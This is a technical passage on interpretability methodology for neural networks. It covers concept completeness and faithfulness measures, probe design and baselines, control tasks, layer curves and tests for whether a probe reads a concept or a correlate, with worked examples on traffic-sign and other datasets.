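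Completeness and information differ for the six traffic-sign concepts. These concepts divide the 43 sign types into six groups, and the best possible guess is right for one type in each group, or 6 times in 43. That gives a completeness of only 0.12 relative to a network with 98% accuracy. The uncertainty coefficient is higher, at 0.35, because narrowing 43 types down to eight or 17 provides information even if the final guess is usually wrong.

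The score of Yeh and colleagues compares predictions with the true label, so it can't show whether the concepts reproduce the network's mistakes. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, use the network's own output instead. Their completeness error is the smallest typical gap (a root mean squared error) between the network's output and any function of the concepts. They prove that

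$$\text{completeness error} \le \text{fidelity error} \le L \times \text{reconstruction error}$$

The reconstruction error measures how much the activations rebuilt from the concepts differ from the original ones. The fidelity error is the resulting difference in the output when the network's later layers process the rebuilt activations, and *L* limits how much those layers can magnify a difference. A small reconstruction error therefore guarantees that the set of concepts is nearly complete. The set may still be nearly complete when the error is large, because the lost part of the activations may have had no effect on the output.

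### Complex surrogates and unfaithful explanations

The function that turns concepts back into an output is called a surrogate, and a powerful one can make a concept explanation look better than it is. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) shows this for methods that discover concepts automatically. These methods typically show the reader a few concepts for each class and how important each one is. An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the network computes its output. But if getting from the displayed concepts to the output requires a second neural network, the reader still doesn't know how the original network reached its answer.

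Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on three explanations of known quality. The first, a perfect explanation, used the weights of the network's own last layer as concepts and importances. The second kept the concepts but randomized the importances, and the third and worst randomized both. Scores on a sound measure should fall from the first to the third. The network was a ResNet-50 adapted to classify photographs of objects, and the table shows how often the surrogate's top class matched the network's.

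| Surrogate | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained two-layer network, as in Yeh and colleagues | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| Reconstruction followed by the original last layer | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| Linear sum of concepts times importances | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

Random concepts scored far higher than the perfect explanation with the trained surrogate. This surrogate had about a million trainable parameters, and random directions presumably preserve enough of the activations for a model of that size to recover the class. When Kumar and Ahuja trained it with a different loss, all three explanations scored about 6%, which is no more useful. The reconstruction surrogate does not use the importances, so its score could not show that they were random.

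The linear surrogate, part of a measure called SURF, has no parameters to train. SURF uses the top class and also compares the probabilities of all classes, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The surrogate's 97.5% in the middle column looks like a failure too, but the difference in probabilities was 0.86.

They then applied SURF to seven existing methods, with five concepts per class. On the object photographs, ICE matched the network's top class 98.9% of the time, but its probabilities were off by 0.63. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features at a time, had the smallest error, at 0.195. The method of Yeh and colleagues had an error of 0.88.

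These results are strong evidence against judging explanations by a flexible surrogate, but they do not show that the concepts lack information. A linear sum can't express an exclusive-or, so the two light switches would fail a linear test even though together they determine the class. SURF also applies only to a network's last layer, where the true computation is linear. A flexible surrogate is suitable for measuring how much information a set of concepts contains, provided that random directions serve as a comparison, while a simple one is better for testing whether the given explanation accounts for the output. With a few yes-or-no labels, neither surrogate is necessary, because one can count the classes for every combination of concepts.

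### True labels or outputs, human labels or probe scores

Every formula above needs a class and a concept for each image, and both can be chosen in two ways. The class can be the true label or the network's output. The choice hardly matters for the traffic-sign network, which is 98% accurate. If it classifies 196 of the 200 octagonal images as "stop" and the other four as one other class, "octagonal" leaves 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the output, compared with none about the true label. The choice matters much more for the scene classifier that de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also probed, which picks the correct scene out of 365 only 55% of the time.

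Measuring a concept against the true labels can give the opposite result to measuring it against the network's outputs. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili tested their caption-reading network on all four combinations of animal and caption. The caption carried no information about the true animal if the combinations were equally common, but it nearly determined the output. True labels are the right choice for describing the task, and outputs are right for describing the network's behaviour.

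Concept values can come from human labels or a probe's predictions. Human labels are the better starting point because a probe's mistakes change the result. If a probe for "blue" is wrong on 5% of images of every type, its yes-or-no predictions carry 0.47 bits about the class, instead of the 0.69 bits they would carry without errors.

Human labels also need checking. If the 538 surplus images under the published label "Blue" are spread evenly over the 35 types that are not blue, 4.35 bits of uncertainty about the class remain when the label is present, instead of 3, and the label's mutual information with the class drops to 0.49 bits.

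A probe's predictions can also carry too much information. For example, a probe for blue might typically give a raw score of 0.99 for "keep right" and 0.93 for "roundabout". Both count as blue, but the signs can be told apart by their raw scores. Researchers call this leakage and have studied it mainly in concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts first and then the class from them.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give an example in which the class is positive if at least one of two concepts is present. When they gave concept accuracy little weight in training, the scores for the first concept were distributed more like the class than like the concept itself. They speak of leakage when the learned concepts carry more information about the class than the human labels do, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in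 Concept-based Models* (2026) writes the same condition as

$$I(\hat{C};Y) > I(C;Y)$$

where *Ĉ* is the learned concept. This comparison can miss leakage if errors remove as much information as the leak adds. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) avoids the problem by measuring what the prediction adds once the human label is known:

$$I(Y;\hat{C} \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid \hat{C}, C)$$

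Training a probe on a frozen network does not reward it for leaking the class, but its input activations contain a lot of class information, so the same check is worthwhile. Thresholding the probe's score at one half prevents most of the possible leakage, since a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit.

### Class frequencies and small samples

All these measures depend on how common the classes are. If stop signs made up 10% of the images, "octagonal" would carry 0.47 bits about the class instead of 0.16, even with the same signs and the same network. The shares in the concept-by-class table do not depend on class frequencies, so it is best to start from those shares, choose frequencies that match the question, and state the choice.

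The images used to train a probe are unsuitable for this calculation. Exactly half of them contain the concept, so "octagonal" and "blue" would both appear to carry exactly 1 bit of information.

Small samples cause a different error, because chance differences between classes look like information. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) corrects for this by subtracting *d*/2*N* from the estimate, where *N* is the number of images and *d* is the degrees of freedom. For a table of 43 classes and a yes-or-no concept, *d* is 42 × 1 = 42. The correction is in natural units, and dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits. With all 8,600 images, it is a negligible 0.004 bits. With ten images per type, it is 0.07 bits, nearly half of the true value for "octagonal".

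The problem is much worse for sets of concepts, because ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 possible combinations. A combination that occurs in only one image appears to determine the class perfectly. Mandros and colleagues illustrated the effect with 1,000 samples of five variables and a target, all independent and each with four possible values. The estimated fraction of information rose with each variable they added, although the true value was always 0.

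They estimate the bias by permutation. Shuffling the class labels among the images keeps every class and every concept as common as before but breaks any link between them. The average mutual information over many shuffles is therefore the amount to expect from chance, and subtracting it corrects the original estimate. Mandros and colleagues calculate this average exactly, but a thousand random shuffles are enough for most purposes. The shuffles also provide a significance test. If fewer than 5% of them reach the value from the real data, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. *Measuring Approximate Functional Dependencies* (2023) describes another correction, Laplace smoothing, which adds a small constant to the counts.

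Shuffling is less dependable for a probe's scores than for human labels. *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars* (2019) warns that shuffling may fail to reveal the bias when the two variables are projections of very high-dimensional data, and a probe's score is a projection of hundreds of activations. Scores should at least come from images that the probe did not see in training. If several photographs show the same physical sign, they should stay together in the shuffle because they are not independent.

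The test is a good way to decide whether "pole" is truly irrelevant. With 8,600 independent images, a mutual information of 0.01 bits between "pole" and the sign type would be well above the 0.004 bits expected by chance, so the test would reject independence. But 0.01 bits would be only 0.2% of the class entropy, so "pole" could still serve as a negative control for most purposes.

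## Training the probe and setting its baselines

Counting labels can show whether "pole" is independent of the sign type, but testing whether the network's activations encode it requires a probe. The experimenter must choose a layer, a type of probe, the training data and a score, and then needs baselines for that score. A "blue ground" probe that is right on 95% of images is less impressive than it sounds, because always guessing "not blue" is right on 81% of them and inferring the answer from the sign type is right on all of them.

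### Four choices before training

The layer determines which activations the probe receives. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) criticizes researchers for often choosing it ad hoc, for example by probing the final layer or by trying several and reporting the best. Trying several is reasonable if the experimenter picks the layer on one set of images and reports the probe's accuracy on another. Otherwise the best layer may have scored highest by chance. Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025), in *Concept Probing*, automate the choice by measuring how informative and how regular each layer's activations are with respect to the concept.

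Early layers can have too many activations to probe in full. Alain and Bengio found that the first layers of one image network had a few million activations, so a single probe for its classes would take up several gigabytes. They suggest keeping a fixed random subset of the activations, or pooling each channel (one feature measured across the whole picture) into a single number. Pooling discards the feature's location, which matters little for a colour but may matter for a shape.

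De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues compared logistic regression with four other types of probe. A ridge classifier is also linear but penalises large weights. LightGBM combines many decision trees. Their neural-network probe has one hidden layer of ten units, so it can combine activations in non-linear ways. A mapping network has the same structure but penalises its weights. It also searches for a useful subset of the probed model's units, which may come from several layers.

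Half of the training images should show the concept, and the other half should come from all the classes. Photographs of the same physical sign should all go in either the training set or the test set.

Accuracy is a good score on evenly split data, but it is a poor guide to how the probe would do on ordinary data. Suppose a probe for "octagonal" is right on 95% of octagonal signs and 95% of the others, so its accuracy on an even split is 95%. If all 43 sign types were equally common, only 31% of the signs it flags would be octagonal, because there would be 42 times as many non-octagonal signs. A common alternative is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random image with the concept a higher score than a random image without it. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and does not depend on how common the concept is.

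### How the data affects accuracy

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested how much the data matters on eight networks and six datasets. They probed ten or eleven concepts in each dataset, such as "furry" for objects, "hooded" for clothes and "dog" for scenes. The last column of the table shows how well a linear model predicted the concepts from the images alone.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Network's accuracy | Concepts from raw images |
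|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | Vision Transformer | 85.8 million | 84.2% | 59% |
| DeepFashion (12 kinds of clothes) | ResNet101 | 44.5 million | 59.6% | 58% |
| Places365 (365 scenes) | ResNet50 | 28.4 million | 54.7% | 63% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | ResNet50 | 28.4 million | 85.8% | 63% |
| GTSRB (43 traffic signs) | MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | 98% | 84% |
| XTRAINS (synthetic trains) | Three small VGGNets, one per train type | 0.4 to 0.6 million each | 99% | 52% |

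For relevant concepts, probe accuracy rose quickly and began to level off at around 200 training images. With 250 images, about 0.8% of the number needed to train the networks, the probes reached on average 97.3% of their best accuracy. The ridge classifier and the mapping network, which both penalise weights, tended to do best. With the most data available, the mapping network was significantly more accurate than the other four probe types on every network except the one for scenes.

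Probes for concepts that were not relevant to the task needed more images and were still much less accurate. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' explanation is that training puts less pressure on the network to keep such information. That is plausible, but the evidence comes only from the traffic-sign and train datasets, because they counted every concept in the other four as relevant. Another possible explanation is that a probe could get nearly all the relevant traffic-sign concepts right by recognising the sign type, which would not help it detect the irrelevant concept "pole".

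They also built larger and smaller versions of the traffic-sign and train networks and kept those whose accuracy stayed within 1.5% of the original. They found that the largest versions raised probe accuracy by 1.8% on average, though they had expected the extra units to be redundant or even to make probing slightly harder. Shrinking the train networks lowered probe accuracy by 3.9%, perhaps because a small network has to compress what it represents. Shrinking had little effect on the mapping network, probably because it can use units from several layers.

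Experimenters usually avoid probing with images that the network was trained on, in case its activations for familiar images are unusual. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues increased the share of such images in the probe's training set up to 100% and found no significant effect on test accuracy (slope −0.0041, t-test). Reusing the network's training images may therefore help when labelled images are scarce. However, the researchers could test this only on the sign and train networks, which are 98% to 99% accurate on new images. The result might differ for a network that does much worse on new images than on its training images.

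Label errors lowered accuracy more. Flipping a random 20% of the training labels reduced it by 9.3% in relative terms, for example from 90% to about 82%, and the drop was much larger when more than 30% were flipped. Using the original bird labels, which had a similar error rate, reduced it by 13.1%. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the larger drop to these errors not being random, since most were false positives. Some of the drop may also come from wrong labels in the test set, because the researchers also tested on the original labels.

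### What each baseline rules out

A baseline is a score that a probe could reach for some uninteresting reason. Beating it rules out that reason as the whole explanation.

| Baseline | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Majority guess | The probe has learned only how common the concept is |
| Same probe on the raw input | The concept was just as easy to read before the network processed the input |
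| Same probe on an untrained network | The network's structure is enough, without any training |
| Same probe on random labels | The probe could have learned almost any labelling |
| Class alone | The probe has recognised only the class |

Always guessing the majority class gives 81% accuracy for "blue ground" at natural frequencies and 50% on an even split. The raw-input baseline can be much higher, and it averages 84% for the traffic signs. A probe that scores 85% on the signs would therefore show almost nothing about the network, while the same score on the train pictures would be impressive.

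An untrained network, which has the same layers as the trained one but random weights, can still make a concept easier to read, since even random layers transform their input in useful ways. Alain and Bengio showed this for the classes of a network that classifies handwritten digits. Before the network was trained, the error of their linear probes fell from 8% on the input to 2% after the random layers.

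Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that an untrained network is a stronger baseline when the probe gets more training data. They probed text-reading networks for each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) and for its tag in a finer set of 1,327 grammatical tags. When the probe was trained on all the data, about 50,000 sentences, the untrained network was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained one on parts of speech and 8 points behind on the finer tags. With 1% of the data, the untrained network fell below every trained one.

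Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with enough data memorises which words occur together and what tags they get. In support, they found that untrained networks preserved the identity of neighbouring words better than any trained network. If a trained and an untrained network give similar results, the comparison is therefore worth repeating with fewer training examples for the probe.

### Control tasks and selectivity

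Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested directly how much a probe can memorise. They probed ELMo, a language model that produces a list of activations for each word in a sentence, for 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always count as an adverb, for example. Such tags have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. They defined

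$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The table shows their results for parts of speech. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small neural network with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

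The linear probe and the large MLP do equally well on the real task, but the MLP does almost as well at learning arbitrary labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten barely reduced accuracy on the real task and made the probe much more selective. Penalising large weights or training on fewer sentences could also help. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and is the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably help.

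*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on a similar control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By that measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. If the activations make word identity easy to read, they also contribute to that success. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the layer, and is most safely used to compare probes on the same layer.

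Images have no words, so a control task for an image network can use classes, which also recur. The experimenter randomly labels each of the 43 sign types "present" or "absent" and trains the probe to predict the label. Even a linear probe will probably do well in a late layer, because an accurate network has already separated the types there. The probe could then pick out the eight blue types in the same way, without detecting blue. Random labels for individual images are less useful here, because no probe can predict them for new images.

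### The class-only baseline

The concept-by-class table shows how well a probe could do just by recognising the class. Someone who knows only the class *y* should guess "present" if more than half of that class's images show the concept, and "absent" otherwise. The guess is right with probability *P*(*c* | *y*) or 1 − *P*(*c* | *y*), whichever is larger, where *c* means that the concept is present. Averaging over the classes gives the class-only baseline:

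$$A_{\text{class}} = \sum_y P(y)\,\max\big(P(c \mid y),\; 1 - P(c \mid y)\big)$$

Zhang and Bowman used the same idea for words. One of their baselines gave every word its most frequent tag and got 71.6% of the finer grammatical tags right.

In an invented dataset with 36 equally common classes, a concept appears in 90% of the images in six classes and in 5% of the images in the other 30. Based on class alone, the best guess is "present" for the six classes and "absent" for the rest, which is right for (6 × 0.90 + 30 × 0.95) / 36 = 94.2% of images. The concept appears in 19.2% of all images, so always guessing "absent" is right for 80.8%.

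An even split changes these figures because it over-represents images with the concept. The best guess is then "present" for any class in which the concept is more common than average, and the baseline becomes

$$A_{\text{class}}^{\text{even}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y P(y)\,\max\left(\frac{P(c \mid y)}{P(c)},\; \frac{1-P(c \mid y)}{1-P(c)}\right)$$

with all the probabilities taken from the original data. In the example, the guess is right for 78.3% of the images with the concept and 97.9% of those without it, which averages to 88.1%.

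| | Natural frequencies | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 80.8% | 50% |
| Class-only baseline | 94.2% | 88.1% |

A probe that scores 88% on an evenly split test set is 38 points above chance, but it may not have found the concept. A score of 91% on only 200 test images would not show that it had, either, because sampling error alone can move the score by about 4.5 points in either direction.

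The informative images are those with the concept in the 30 classes where it is rare and those without it in the six where it is common. A probe that detects the concept gets these images right, while one that follows the class gets them all wrong. On an even split they make up about 24 of every 200 images, and accuracy on them is worth reporting separately.

Another option is to draw equal numbers of images with and without the concept from each class, which lowers the class-only baseline to 50%. With 200 images per class, the example would yield 840 balanced images, which is plenty for a probe. It would yield none for "blue ground", because that concept never varies within a sign type and so has a class-only baseline of 100%.

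Shuffling the concept labels within each class gives a similar comparison. Each class keeps the same proportion of positive labels, but any other link between labels and images is broken, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only from the class. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with positions instead of classes. Its probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Transplants of early states succeed more often than those of late ones, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on labels shuffled within each position in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

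These calculations should use the class the network outputs, at least as a check, because that is the class the activations lead to. If a probe beats the baseline, the class alone can't explain its success, but the probe may still be detecting a correlate of the concept rather than the concept itself.

### Linear or non-linear probes

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be, partly because they want it to measure different things. Those who prefer linear probes want to know what information the network has already made accessible. Alain and Bengio point out that a classifier's last layer is linear, so training pushes the network to make its classes linearly separable there. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) adds that linear probes are easy to train, easy to compare across layers, and too simple to be mistaken for a network that solves the task by itself.

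A more powerful probe can construct distinctions that the network may not make. Hewitt and Liang's MLP probe often tagged "Systems" in a company's name as a plural proper noun, an error that their linear probe made much less often. They suspect that the MLP found separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" and combined them itself.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the most accurate probe available, however complex. They treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between the activations *H* and the concept *C*. Any probe gives a lower bound:

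$$I(C;H) \ge H(C) - \text{cross-entropy of the probe}$$

Here *H*(*C*) is the entropy of the concept, and the cross-entropy is the probe's average loss on the whole population of inputs. A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound. On this view, it makes no difference whether the probe "learned the task" or the activations "encode the concept".

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues accept that the argument implies a perfect probe would describe the sentence rather than the model. Activations never hold more information than the input, and under mild assumptions a language model's activations hold exactly as much. They therefore measure the gain over a control function, a simplified version of the activations such as the identity of the word alone. For parts of speech, they found that the language model BERT showed a gain over its control in only five of eleven languages.

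The output class can also serve as a control function, because the later layers compute it from the activations. The gain is then the information the activations contain about the concept beyond what the class provides. In the example with 36 classes, knowing the class reduces the concept's entropy from 0.70 to 0.32 bits, so a probe shows a gain only if its cross-entropy is below 0.32 bits.

Simplicity also fails as the only criterion. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) showed that if only very simple probes are allowed, an encoding that just assigns each word a number almost always appears to hold more grammar than BERT. They recommend plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes and comparing the best trade-offs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) combines accuracy and complexity in a single number, roughly the bits needed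 to describe both the probe and the labels it fails to predict. Pimentel and colleagues object that such a number depends on prior assumptions about which probes count as simple.

In practice, the choice between a linear probe and an MLP often matters less than the dispute suggests. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) used linear probes and two-layer MLPs to probe language models for misconceptions. On a dataset with 565 examples, the MLP did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons, possibly because it overfitted. On a dataset with 15,384 examples, it did better in all 12, but only by 0.007 to 0.032 on a score from 0 to 1. One exception is Hewitt and Liang's MLP, which found the word that each word grammatically depends on with 92.3% accuracy, against 89.0% for the nearest equivalent of a linear probe. However, the MLP's accuracy was slightly higher on the control task than on this one.

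A sensible approach is to start with a linear probe, add a small non-linear one, and compare both with the same baselines. If only the non-linear probe succeeds, the information is present but not linearly accessible. Either probe can still infer the concept from the output class, because even a linear probe can decode the class accurately from a late layer.

### Reading a layer curve

A layer curve shows a probe's accuracy at each layer from input to output. Kim and colleagues plotted these curves for several kinds of concept. Accuracy for colours was high at every layer, while accuracy for more abstract concepts such as objects rose in the higher layers. The team took this to confirm the usual account, in which simple features appear in earlier layers than abstract ones.

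The curve for objects fits that account, since it shows objects becoming easier to read as the network processes the image. The curve for colours is weaker evidence because pixel values already record colour, so a probe could read it from an early layer that only passed the pixels on. The raw-input baseline therefore belongs on the same graph, and only accuracy above it reflects the network's processing.

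The same problem occurs with text. *What are They Thinking?* probed a language model for the concept "ambition" and got 87% accuracy from the average of the input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent words before the first layer. Word choice was evidently enough to identify the concept most of the time.

A network can also make a concept harder to read. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) probed the text half of CLIP, a model that matches captions to pictures, for spatial relations. On the paper's scale, where higher is better, a linear probe scored 0.359 on a list of the caption's words but only 0.066 on the last layer. An MLP probe scored only 0.086 on the last layer, so the information does not seem to be stored there in a non-linear form.

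A probe can be highly accurate at a layer that does not compute the concept. Many networks have residual connections, which add each layer's result to what came before, so a concept can remain readable long after the layer that formed it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) therefore looks for the layer where the probe's average score for examples with the concept rises most steeply, rather than the layer with the highest accuracy.

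Small differences in accuracy between layers may also reflect something other than the concept. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe without showing that the layer represents grammar better.

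When a concept is tied to the class, its probe's accuracy may rise towards the output only because the class becomes easier to read. To check, the experimenter can train a second probe at each layer to predict the class, then convert its predictions into concept labels with the concept-by-class table. If the concept probe is clearly more accurate than these converted predictions, class recognition is unlikely to explain its accuracy at that layer. This check is strict for "blue ground", because a class probe that confuses two blue signs still gives the right answer for blue, possibly by detecting the colour.

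## Checking that the probe reads the concept and not a correlate

Even a probe that beats the class-only baseline may be reading a correlate, because training favours any feature that separates the labelled images. A probe for "visible pole" could detect extra space below the sign, since a photograph that includes the pole usually includes more of the scene. A probe for "horse" could rely on grass. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a probe for part of speech can succeed by detecting how common a word is.

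Nobody has labelled most of these correlates, so the experimenter has to look for them.

### Probes trained without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke tested how well a probe can do without ever being shown the concept. They probed a late layer of a ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of object from the Broden collection, such as "building", "dog" and "car".

1. Train a standard probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
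2. Run it on more images without horses, and keep 50 that it wrongly flags as showing one.
3. Train a second probe to separate these false positives from the 50 horse-free images in step 1. No image in its training set shows a horse.
4. Test both probes on the same 100 images with a horse and 100 without.

Across the 148 concepts, the standard probes averaged 81% accuracy and the false-positive probes 74%. The false-positive probes, which were trained without examples of the concept, therefore achieved about three quarters of the standard probes' gain over guessing. The two probes' directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together.

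These results show that an accuracy in the seventies is weak evidence that a probe has found its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also conclude that the false-positive probes rely entirely on correlates, but this does not follow. The false positives are images that scored high along the standard probe's direction, so a probe trained on them will have a somewhat similar direction by construction. Suppose the standard probe had found a good "horse" direction in noisy activations. Its false positives would be images without horses that happened to score high on that direction, and a probe trained on them would learn roughly the same direction and so detect real horses too. False positives may also have features that are part of the concept, as a cow has legs and a coat like a horse's.

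In a separate test of whether the probes relied on the background, the researchers replaced everything around the object in the test images with a random picture that did not contain the concept. The standard probes' accuracy fell from 0.829 to 0.551, barely above guessing.

The probe's accuracy would drop like this if it relied on backgrounds, but also if the pasted images distorted the network's activations. The network was not trained on cut-out objects pasted into unrelated scenes, and some of the objects cover as little as 1% of the picture. If the pasted images raise all the scores or lower all of them, a probe with a fixed threshold will be right about half the time, even if it still ranks horses above everything else.

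Probes that had learned from outlines of the objects fell only from 0.633 to 0.590, so the new backgrounds had not completely erased the objects. Yet the best of the ten probe variants reached only 0.607 on these images. A useful control would paste each horse into the background of another horse picture. This uses the same editing but keeps the grass, so any accuracy it restores must come from the background.

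The standard probes partly captured their concepts. A small push along the "dog" direction raised the network's scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes.

### Why a probe uses a correlate it does not need

A probe for horses may also use grass, even when the activations show horses clearly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, under conditions chosen to favour the probe. They assume that the network is frozen, that its activations split cleanly into features caused by the concept and features for the network's main task, and that a linear probe could classify every training example correctly from the concept's features alone.

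The probe chooses the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. The last assumption is that the main-task features also separate the concept's presence from its absence among the examples nearest to the boundary of a probe that uses only the concept's features. Under these assumptions, the probe with the largest margin always gives some weight to the main-task features.

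An invented example with one "horse" feature and one "grass" feature shows why.

| Image | Horse feature | Grass feature | Distance from boundary, horse feature only | Distance, both features weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint horse on grass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Clear horse on sand | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Horse-like rock on sand | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Empty meadow | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

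Both probes classify all four images correctly. The probe that uses only the horse feature has a margin of 1, and the one that also uses grass has a margin of 1.41, the largest possible here. Training for the largest margin therefore produces the probe that uses grass. The two probes disagree on a new image of a faint horse on sand, with a horse feature of 0.8 and a grass feature of −1. The horse-only probe classifies it correctly, but the mixed probe adds the two numbers, gets −0.2 and misses the horse.

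The result also matters for logistic regression, which, under mild conditions, approaches the same boundary when trained long enough on separable data. Such data are common in probing. All 148 standard object probes classified their training images perfectly, because the probes trained on only 100 images and a layer has far more activations than that. The proof does not establish how much weight the correlate gets, which may be very little.

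Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without these assumptions. In one, they trained a language network to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, using only examples without negation words such as "nobody" and "never". They then probed its activations for negation. When negation and contradiction were unrelated in the probe's data, the probe scored about 50%, so it found no sign of negation. The probe's accuracy rose as the researchers made the two labels agree more often, even though what the network had learned stayed the same.

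The probe was evidently detecting contradiction. If the two labels agree in 80% of examples, guessing one from the other is 80% accurate, so the class-only baseline would reveal this error. The problem was subtler when the activations did contain the concept. The probe was about 94.5% accurate without any correlation, and its accuracy still rose as the correlation grew. An experimenter could easily mistake that rise for a clearer representation of the concept.

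### Correlated concepts in birds and traffic signs

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, measured how strongly concept labels correlate in the CUB bird photographs and a set of German traffic signs. The most correlated pairs included yellow belly and yellow underparts for birds, and octagonal shape and the "stop" symbol for signs. The researchers trained networks to predict the concepts directly instead of probing a frozen network, but a probe trained on the same labels would have the same correlations in its training data.

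Heidemann and colleagues took pairs of concepts and compared accuracy on images that show both or neither with accuracy on images that show only one. A model that has learned both concepts should do about equally well on the two groups. For birds, the model did worse on images with only one concept when the pair was strongly correlated. For signs, they could compare only 18 of 903 pairs because the collection had too few suitable images for the rest. They couldn't compare "octagonal" and "stop" because they assigned the labels by sign type, and the two never occur apart.

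The digits 1 and 2 were the most correlated of the 18 pairs, with a coefficient of 0.64. The model was less accurate for the digit 2 on images with only one of the digits, but about equally accurate for the digit 1 on both groups. Editing the images gave different results, because removing the 1 barely changed the prediction for either digit, while removing the 2 changed both. The researchers suspect that other correlated features were involved. Relying on a single test is therefore risky.

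Computer-generated pictures of solid shapes allowed more control. In one dataset, a ring and a many-sided ball always appeared together or not at all. When tested on pictures in which the two shapes appeared independently, the trained model identified the ring with 99.5% accuracy and the ball with 43.1%, so it had learned the ring and used it to predict the ball. In another dataset the correlation was 0.89, and an ordinary test set with the same correlation did not reveal the problem, as often happens when the test set is drawn in the same way as the training set.

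The network being probed can also merge two concepts. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained networks on different versions of a dataset of coloured shapes. When every combination was equally common, the probe directions for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When red and triangle occurred only together, the two directions were almost as similar as repeated estimates of the same concept's direction. Different colours also often had opposing directions, because each shape could have only one colour. A "red" probe therefore also detects "not blue" and "not green".

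### Testing within one class

Testing a concept within a single class predates modern probes. Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009), in *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, worried that a classifier for "wheel" trained on cars, buses and trains would learn "metallic" instead. They therefore selected image features that distinguished cars with visible wheels from cars without, and did the same for other classes. Both groups of cars are metallic, so detecting metal doesn't help separate them.

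The labels "wheel" and "metallic" had a correlation of 0.71 in the training collection and 0.17 in a new collection of other objects. On the new objects, ordinary classifiers' predictions for the two attributes had a correlation of 0.56. Selecting features within classes reduced this to 0.28, much closer to the true value of 0.17.

For a probe, the test has four steps.

1. Choose classes in which a reasonable number of images show the concept and a reasonable number don't.
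2. Train the probe as usual, then score it on new images from one class at a time. AUROC is a better score than accuracy here, because a threshold set for all classes together may be wrong for one of them.
3. Average the scores over the classes and compare the result with 0.5.
4. Train a second probe on images from a single class, so that it can't use the class, and compare the two on the same test images.

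A single class rarely has enough images for a firm result. If 24 of 60 stop-sign images show a pole, a useless probe's AUROC can differ from 0.5 by about 0.15 by chance. If the other sign types have similar numbers, averaging over all 43 types reduces this deviation to about 0.02.

Kumar and colleagues propose a score for the comparison in step 4. They use only the images in which the concept and the class break their usual pattern, such as sentences that contain a negation but no contradiction:

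$$\psi = \left|1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the ordinary probe}}{\text{accuracy of the single-class probe}}\right|$$

If the ordinary probe gets 60% of these images right and the single-class probe gets 90%, the score is 0.33. A score of 0 means the ordinary probe does no worse than one that could not have learned the class.

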